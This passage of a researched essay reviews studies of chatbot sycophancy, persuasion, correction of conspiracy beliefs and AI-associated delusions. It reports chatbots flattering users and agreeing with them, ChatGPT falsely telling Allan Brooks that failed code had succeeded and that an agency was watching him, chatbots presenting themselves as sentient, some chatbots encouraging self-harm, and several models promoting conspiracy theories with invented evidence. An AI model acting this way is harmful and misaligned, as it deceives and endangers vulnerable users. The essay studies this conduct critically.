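Even a default chatbot can mislead people in some tasks, as it did in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle. There it could contribute little except examples, which did little to show people where their guesses were wrong. In the 30-decision experiment, by contrast, more than a third of the points the default chatbot raised counted against the user's leaning.

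Premise 2 is weaker for some chatbots than for others. A chatbot that selects facts to support its user can make that user more certain in a single conversation. But if it favors the user's view and still mentions the other side, it may do no harm, and it may help on unfamiliar questions.

### Do people see through the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that real people, like the users in their mathematical model, discount the agreement they expect. If they are right, agreement misleads people only when there is more of it than they are used to, or when they don't realise it is there.

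Two of their results are consistent with this. The chatbot with the extra instruction, which was more agreeable than any chatbot participants were likely to have used, produced less convergence. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among those who used them less. But the frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may simply have paid more attention to them.

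The other experiments make this explanation harder to accept, because people can hardly discount a slant they don't notice. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded agreeable chatbots as unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described them as "objective" or "fair." In University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, the researcher Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that a chatbot may seem more authentic when it quietly moves toward their opinion in a neutral tone. Daniel might therefore discount praise for his perceptiveness but still accept a one-sided list of studies.

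A simpler explanation is that people had thought mainly of reasons for their own leaning, so even a few opposing ones were new to them. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of this and didn't find them. Opposing arguments were not associated with larger changes in people's choices than supporting arguments were. People converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, which suggests that they were learning something. They did not converge more when they chatted for longer, as they might have if the chat had merely given them time to think. These findings are correlational, because the researchers didn't control which facts came up. Discounting is a plausible explanation of the result, but nobody has yet observed people doing it.

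### Do people want more agreement?

If users reward chatbots for agreeing with them, companies have a reason to make their products more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13 percent more willing to return for similar advice. Rathje and colleagues also found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones.

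Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the default chatbot over a more sycophantic one. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was of borderline significance.

These findings are compatible because the experiments offered people different alternatives. People can prefer approval to criticism without preferring extra approval to the ordinary amount. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) tested the whole range at once, using four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions were mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions.

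The instructions made a large difference to accuracy. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right answer in the end 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. Two hundred people then discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version an average of 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the default version. They did not rate either sycophantic version measurably higher than the default.

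So people seem to dislike being contradicted, but to gain little from chatbots agreeing with them more than they already do. That would give companies no commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but it might make them reluctant to make chatbots much less so. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of models found no trend toward more or less sycophancy since 2024, which is consistent with this. However, Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. A warmer version that was just as accurate might have pleased people more.

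The same experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks of the more popular chatbots. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19 percent of discussions with the objective version and 28 percent with the default. People lost confidence in their view in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the default. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are uncertain because only about 50 people used each version. The four versions did not differ measurably in how often people changed their opinions, in either direction, or in the final quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with the chatbots' help.

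### One conversation and many

Daniel has been talking to his chatbot for months, but the participants in these experiments talked to theirs for minutes. The researchers measured the effect straight after the conversations, so their results don't show whether it lasts or accumulates. If a political conversation added 2.68 points of extremity every evening, someone who began at 80 out of 100 would reach 100 on the eighth evening, but if the effect wore off overnight, they would still be at 80 after a year. Anything in between is also possible. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot's effect neither grew nor shrank over ten decisions, but each decision was about a new subject. Few experiments have lasted longer, though one on advice-seeking ran for three weeks.

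A chatbot may also become more agreeable over time. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a profile built from two weeks of someone's conversations made several models more agreeable. So a chatbot that mentions the other side on Daniel's first evening may do so less often by his fiftieth. By then he may have learned to discount its encouragement or come to rely on it.

Participants also didn't choose their chatbot, and researchers usually chose the subject. Outside a laboratory, people who enjoy agreement can keep returning to a chatbot that provides it, and those who find it irritating can stop. If the people who return most are also the easiest to mislead, an average across all users will understate the harm to heavy users. The limited evidence on this is reassuring, since frequent users in the 30-decision experiment converged more than others, and participants were keener to consult a chatbot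 about questions with a correct answer than about moral ones. But using AI tools every week is very different from discussing the same suspicion with a chatbot every night.

An average can also combine people who respond in opposite ways. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 participants, suggests that chatbots arguing from a political standpoint are more convincing to moderates. People with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. This finding is exploratory, but a similar split could exist among people whose chatbot agrees with them.

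Rare, severe reactions are even harder to detect. If a chatbot's agreement caused a delusion in one in 10,000 users, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include nobody who reacted that way. Even if it included one, a three-minute conversation would almost certainly end before anyone could tell.

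## Chatbots that correct, and the comparison with social media

A chatbot can also tell Daniel that he is wrong. The strongest argument that his evenings are safer than Ruth's depends on this, and has little to do with the absence of other people. If chatbots contradict false beliefs and people listen to the corrections, a private conversation could leave someone better informed than an online group would.

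In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in the journal *Science* in which people named a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among the most committed believers.

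### Why the conversations work

People might have changed their minds because the chatbot had good evidence, because they trusted it as a neutral machine, or because a polite conversation made them less defensive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and a language model condensed the description into a short statement. The participant rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot, and then rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the conversation.

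| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the chatbot to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

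Only the last change made a reliable difference. Without evidence, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could detect only differences of about six points or more, so trust and courtesy may still have smaller effects.

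In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of the people who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23 percent afterward thought the opposite. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons worked about 79 percent as well as a full conversation.

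Suppose Daniel tells a chatbot that the headaches on his street began in March, when a phone mast went up. Sympathy probably won't change his mind, but he might reconsider if the chatbot points out that the phone company didn't switch the mast on until May. His sister is unlikely to know that. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as chatbots if they could supply comparable evidence, but no human knows enough to answer every theory people might raise.

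Brady and Finkel object that researchers designed these chatbots to challenge people. Daniel's chatbot has no instructions to challenge him. The experiments show that he could benefit from being corrected, but not that his chatbot will correct him.

### Beliefs that friends and family share

In the second experiment, participants whose friends and family shared their theory more widely did not respond measurably less to the chatbot. They should have responded less if a crowd makes beliefs harder to shift. Before the conversations, participants used a slider to show how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Even in the quarter of participants with the most support, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an irrelevant one did.

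This is some evidence that Ruth would be no harder to correct than Daniel, but it is weaker than it looks. For participants as a whole, the equivalent figure was about 13 points. The effect was an estimated 6.5 points smaller for someone whose whole circle agreed with them than for someone with no support, with a margin of error from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger. Although the researchers' statistical test favoured no relationship, a close circle of believers could still reduce the benefit considerably.

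An online group of several hundred people also differs from friends and relatives who agree. Every participant talked to the chatbot alone and rated the theory again immediately afterwards. But Ruth would go back to her group that evening, where somebody could tell her the phone company had paid for the chatbot's answers.

Such a warning might weaken the chatbot's effect without removing it. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, they found that belief fell by about two more points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still became 10.7 points less confident in their theories. Belief also seemed to fall less among people who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak. The distrust found in an echo chamber therefore seems to protect a false belief only partially, at least when the outsider is a chatbot.

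### Conspiracy theories a few days old

A chatbot can draw on decades of evidence against the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, but it has much less evidence about an event from last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed it with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to a chatbot about something else.

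In both experiments, the corrective chatbot lowered belief by about seven points more than the irrelevant conversation did, and by about six points more than the list of facts. In the conversations about the man who shot at Trump, whose motives were almost entirely unknown, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on warning people not to assume a plot before more was known.

The list did much worse than the single message in the other study, perhaps because everybody received the same list, while the message addressed each person's own reasons. If so, a leaflet about mast safety would do less for Daniel than a direct answer to his point about March.

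The longer-term results were mixed. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months later, people who had earlier talked to the corrective chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new incident. The Kirk conversations slightly reduced people's general belief in conspiracies, but had no measurable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church several weeks later.

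### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy

The same method can make people's beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers instructed a chatbot to argue against the theory with some of them and for it with others.

The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, and promoted the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49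 to 99 percent after a conversation full of invented evidence.

People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the corrective one's and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to it. But the corrective chatbot produced more very large changes, moving 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for the misleading one.

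After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, the participant who worried about aircraft finished at 10 percent after a similar correction. So beliefs that a chatbot creates can be easy to correct, which is one thing "safer" could mean. But these beliefs were only minutes old, whereas Daniel has held his for months and nobody has told him that his chatbot might be misleading him.

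In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued against conspiracy theories, it still lowered belief by about as much as before, 11.0 points, but when it argued for them, it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts.

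When the chatbot did promote the theory, it kept about 64 percent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues explain that a chatbot can mislead with true statements by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The factual sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulations misled users in much the same way.

The fourth experiment compared four models and gave each permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied when told to promote a theory, and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they argued for one. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was told to, and argued against it in most of the others. On average, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to mislead. A company can therefore build a chatbot that resists promoting falsehoods, but the other three models promoted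 them readily.

Each of these chatbots took a side in advance, whatever the user thought, so none was a sycophant in the usual sense. The participants were also undecided, unlike Daniel. But the experiments do show that people struggle to tell good evidence from bad when a chatbot presents it, so Daniel probably won't notice if his chatbot invents a study to please him.

### What people would post

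In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after their conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. (Nobody actually published anything, for ethical reasons.)

After people talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. A chatbot that promoted the theory had much less effect on sharing. Claude and Grok increased the proportion who would share a supportive post by just under nine points, which was of borderline statistical significance, and Gemini made no measurable difference. Yet these three models had changed private belief by broadly similar amounts in both directions.

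Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public, since sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. This gives premise 4 some support, because someone misled by a chatbot may keep the error to himself. The same caution might restrain Ruth less, because her group rewards alarming posts about the mast.

### Facts, conversations and single messages

Political persuasion also seems to depend heavily on information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, for about nine minutes on average. The most effective of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction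 to be as persuasive as possible.

Giving the chatbot information about the participant beforehand added less than half a point. But people can state their reasons during any conversation, so this result doesn't rule out that they respond best when the chatbot addresses those reasons.

Chatbots instructed to imitate deep canvassing, which has worked for human campaigners, did worse than those given the simple instruction. This may be because chatbots can produce many facts but have no personal experiences to share in return for the voter's.

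When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than the reason it was persuasive, because explicitly telling another model to fabricate information didn't make that model more persuasive.

Conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison, and 52 percent more persuasive in another. This means the message was 71 percent as persuasive as the conversation in the first comparison and 66 percent as persuasive in the second. Both figures are consistent with the finding that a single message worked 79 percent as well as a conversation about conspiracy theories, because the margin of error for that estimate runs from 58 to 101 percent.

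Conversation therefore probably adds something, but most of the effect comes from the content. If somebody posted a well-researched answer to Ruth's own reasons, it might help her nearly as much as a chatbot. The chatbot's practical advantage is that it can write such an answer in seconds for anyone who asks.

The political effects also faded more than the effects on conspiracy beliefs did. About 40 percent of the immediate change remained after a month.

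### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment closer to everyday life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

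Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to comment on basic income. The researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, but 40 percent of the people using the covert version never had a conversation in which the subject came up. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60 percent, they moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, or a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to have a weak effect even when they occur.

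Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. By the same reasoning, these experiments may also overstate the benefits of chatbots that correct false beliefs. Someone with a mild false belief about phone masts may never mention it to a chatbot, so the chatbot never corrects it. Daniel brings up the mast most evenings, so it matters a great deal whether the chatbot corrects him or agrees.

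### Do chatbots pull people toward the experts?

Dan Williams, the philosopher who called language models "anti-social media," believes that they will usually correct people. In his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (dated 3 March 2026 by Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026), he argues that social media gave influence to popular ideas that experts and editors used to keep out, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He thinks chatbots shift influence back toward experts, which he calls "technocratising."

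In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams says that AI companies hope to profit by giving everyone expert-level intelligence, which conflicts with producing partisan or misleading answers, and that false information also carries legal and reputational risks. Williams also thinks that people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot, because human experts can seem condescending.

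Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation "introduce genuine biases," but expects chatbots to remain much more reliable than most of the alternatives. The comparison is with what people would otherwise read, so a chatbot that is wrong about the mast one time in five may still be an improvement for somebody whose only other source is Ruth's group.

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tested the idea later that month with survey data on Americans' political opinions. UnHerd (2026), in a critical article by James Rosen-Birch, describes the method. Language models acted as users and discussed politics with leading chatbots. Half of these simulated users were told what to believe, based on the survey. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new opinion by weighting the original view at 80 percent and the chatbot's reply at 20 percent.

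In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reports that every chatbot moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. This remained true on average when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

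Rosen-Birch objects that simulated users can't show how real people would react, and that the 20 percent weight is arbitrary. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch justified the weight with Hackenburg and colleagues' research on political persuasion, which used chatbots instructed to change people's minds. Rosen-Birch also accuses him of ignoring sycophancy, but this seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch says the result held after he accounted for sycophancy.

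The objection to the weight affects the size of the result more than its direction. If two users hold opinions at 0 and 100 on a scale, and the chatbot's replies to them fall at 40 and 60, a weight of 20 percent moves the users to 8 and 92, while a weight of 5 percent moves them to 2 and 98. They end up closer together either way, as long as real people move toward the chatbot's reply at all. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which real people's choices converged after a chat, suggests that they sometimes do, although most of its questions weren't political.

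*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, questions the political scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the survey questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. The exchange, known only from the blogger's account, appears to be Burn-Murdoch's only response to the critics.

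The blogger also points out that moderate opinions can be false and that some fringe ones may prove right. That matters less for Daniel, because his belief about the mast is wrong.

*AI Pandering*, a political science preprint, seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch. It tested how ChatGPT responded to simulated users with different politics and found that the chatbot pandered most to those with extreme views, sometimes even encouraging them to act on those views. But a reply can pander and still moderate. If a user's view is at 100 and a neutral answer would be at 50, a reply at 80 flatters the user but is still less extreme than they are. It would make the user more extreme only if it went beyond 100, or if the user took it as confirmation and grew surer of a view they already held. Burn-Murdoch's formula leaves out the second possibility, which matters most for a delusional spiral.

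There is better evidence from real people that chatbots can moderate opinion when designed to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that chatbots reduced polarization in two online trials with representative American samples.

Another weakness of Burn-Murdoch's comparison is that he measured the opinions of people who post on social media, but estimated how chatbots' replies would change a user's opinion. A feed full of extreme posts may have little effect on its readers, and the experiments on real feeds found mostly small effects. A fair comparison would measure the effects of both social media and chatbots on their users.

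### The missing trial

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a social media feed or a chatbot and then compared their beliefs. This is a serious gap because, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would be doing without it.

Tappin's examples show that the measured benefit of a chatbot depends heavily on what it is compared with. In one study, people who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety became more accurate than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. Studies that compared chatbots with material written by experts had mixed results, and in some the chatbot left people less accurate.

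The study closest to the missing trial compared a chatbot with a social media platform, but it measured loneliness. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. However, a chatbot that makes Daniel less lonely could still mislead him about the mast.

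Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Based on respondents' own accounts, AI was nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make them doubt their beliefs. This is some evidence against chatbots being safer, since someone who is wrong needs a reason to doubt. But a social media feed can also make people doubt things that are true, such as the safety of vaccines, and people aren't always good judges of what has influenced them.

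Ideally, researchers would find people who had just begun to worry about a phone mast, send half of them to a group like Ruth's and half to a chatbot like Daniel's, and ask them all the same questions six months later. This would be hard to justify, because both settings might do harm. It would be easier to ask ordinary users to spend half an hour of their daily feed time with a default chatbot instead. That would show which is safer for the average person, though probably not for someone like Daniel.

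## Delusions that grew in chatbot conversations

Experiments on ordinary users are too small and brief to reveal rare, severe reactions, so most of what researchers know about them comes from interviews, chat logs and hospital records.

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Newspapers often write about "AI psychosis," but Au Yeung and colleagues point out that most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms. "AI-associated delusions" is a more careful name for delusions that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use, because it doesn't imply that the chatbot caused them.

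### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The *New York Times* later analysed his whole chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints its account. When Brooks remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, the chatbot called this "incredibly insightful." According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), a longer account in *Toronto Life*, the chatbot told him after only 36 messages that he had "pierced the veil."

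Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked that night whether he sounded delusional. The chatbot answered, "Not even remotely crazy," and added that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Over the next few days they worked out a theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence and asked it for proof. It wrote real computer programs to test the theory on secret codes, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. It then told him he had broken the encryption that protects the world's banks and needed to warn the authorities. He wrote to security agencies and dozens of experts, almost none of whom replied. The chatbot said they were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. He began checking for a black van before he left the house.

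Brooks spent about 300 hours on these conversations in three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words, and the chatbot wrote more than a million. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later applied the company's own safety tools to one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him by calling him unique in 91 percent.

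### Fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. Each answer built on the conversation before it, so the reassurances weren't independent opinions. The *Times* gave excerpts from the middle of the conversation to two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. The earlier messages seem to have mattered more than which company had built the chatbot.

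Premise 3 depends on other people correcting someone in this position. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were excited, and his best friend replied, "You might be onto something!" His older brother was alarmed and told him to snap out of it. When Brooks reported this to the chatbot, it argued at length that his brother was mistaken and added that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what’s under the veil." By then Brooks trusted the chatbot more, so he started playing the subject down with his brother.

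Brooks was therefore in an echo chamber, not just an epistemic bubble. A friend of another chatbot user told 404 Media that talking with that user felt like talking to "a cult member," though a chatbot had convinced that person too.

Another chatbot, Gemini, eventually helped Brooks. When he had described his theory to it earlier in May, it replied that if the theory worked, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history." On 24 May, puzzled that no expert had answered him, he started a new conversation with Gemini, described the discovery as hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

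The *Times* credits Gemini's fresh look at the story. Gemini's earlier reply suggests that the wording of the question also mattered, since Brooks had first asked in a way that invited praise.

Other people have come out of similar episodes after encountering something their chatbot hadn't already explained away. Joe Alary, from a suburb of Toronto, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion and a theory of physics, until programmers he had hired told him that his files contained nothing usable. A man in New York State bought a $900 computer setup to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts how he recognised himself in a newspaper article about Brooks. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a student describes recovering in hospital with sleep and medication. But people who still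 believe their chatbot are unlikely to give interviews about having been deluded, so published stories probably make recovery look easier than it is.

Two professionals disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of mania, a state of extreme energy and confidence in which people often barely sleep. She also thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist said that he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. His belief wasn't fixed in the psychiatric sense, since he kept questioning it and gave it up within an afternoon. He may therefore never have had a delusion, even though he was in a delusional spiral. The conversations still harmed him. He lost sleep, did badly at work and had suicidal thoughts when the spiral ended.

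### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across several such cases, using 391,562 messages from 19 people. These are apparently the same people whose logs Mehta and colleagues used to study the feedback loop between chatbot and user.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviour by users or chatbots, such as voicing a delusion or claiming to have feelings. A language model then read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, a score of at least seven counted as a match. The researchers also labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched the researchers' majority label 78 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, this agreement was nearly as high as the agreement among the researchers.

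The chatbot ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages. For example, it told one person that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. It presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. About half the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

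After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help in 56 percent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

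These figures describe conversations that had already gone badly wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, through public announcements, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation that Brooks helped to build. They then excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't show how often chatbot conversations lead to delusions. It also contains no heavy users who stayed well, so nobody can tell whether 37.5 percent is unusually high. 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery.

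The closest comparison comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a passage quoted by Willison. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. These percentages count whole conversations with a different chatbot, so they aren't directly comparable to those from the 19 logs. But spiritual awakening and romantic attachment are two of the three main themes that Au Yeung and colleagues identify in reported delusions (the third is a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike), so chatbots may be most agreeable on the subjects where agreement is most dangerous.

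### How common such cases are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 560,000 people. No newer estimate seems to have replaced it, and researchers were still citing it a year later.

Many of these people may have been ill anyway. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder every year, according to Columbia Magazine. About a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT. If those users were typical, about 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder each year even without chatbots, and others would still be ill from earlier years.

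The estimate is also hard to check. Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified the worrying conversations, and notes the company's own warning that later figures may not be comparable. Because the problem is so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would raise 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people. Moore and colleagues found that 12 of the 81 messages their language model had flagged as suicidal were not. Detectors also miss people who hide their symptoms, so the true number could be higher or lower. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

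Hospital records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot companies. Two research teams, one in Denmark and one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, have searched such records for mentions of chatbots.

PsyPost reports that the Danish team searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed, and Neuroscience News reports that they believe many more went undetected. In the American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes to see whether chatbot use had made the psychosis worse.

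| Source | People counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 800 million weekly ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Danish records | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 38 patients (0.07%) possibly harmed by a chatbot |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 28 patients (0.013%) with psychosis that chatbot use had worsened |

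The two figures of 0.07 percent match by coincidence. One is the share of users with symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, and the other is the share of patients harmed in any way over nearly three years. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but it is about a fifth as large and measures something different from both of the 0.07 percent figures.

Both hospital figures are probably too low, because a case appears in the records only if someone mentioned the chatbot and someone else wrote it down. The figures also leave out people like Brooks who never went to a psychiatric clinic. However, the psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what doctors are seeing "seems very different" from the cases in the press. Severe cases do occur, but nobody has a reliable figure yet for how many.

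### Which came first

Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot could play in a psychotic illness. As a catalyst, it sets off symptoms in someone who was healthy. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. As an object, it is what the delusion is about. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for more than a century.

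Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an amplifier for 18 of their 28 patients, an object for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for none. One patient didn't fit any of these categories.

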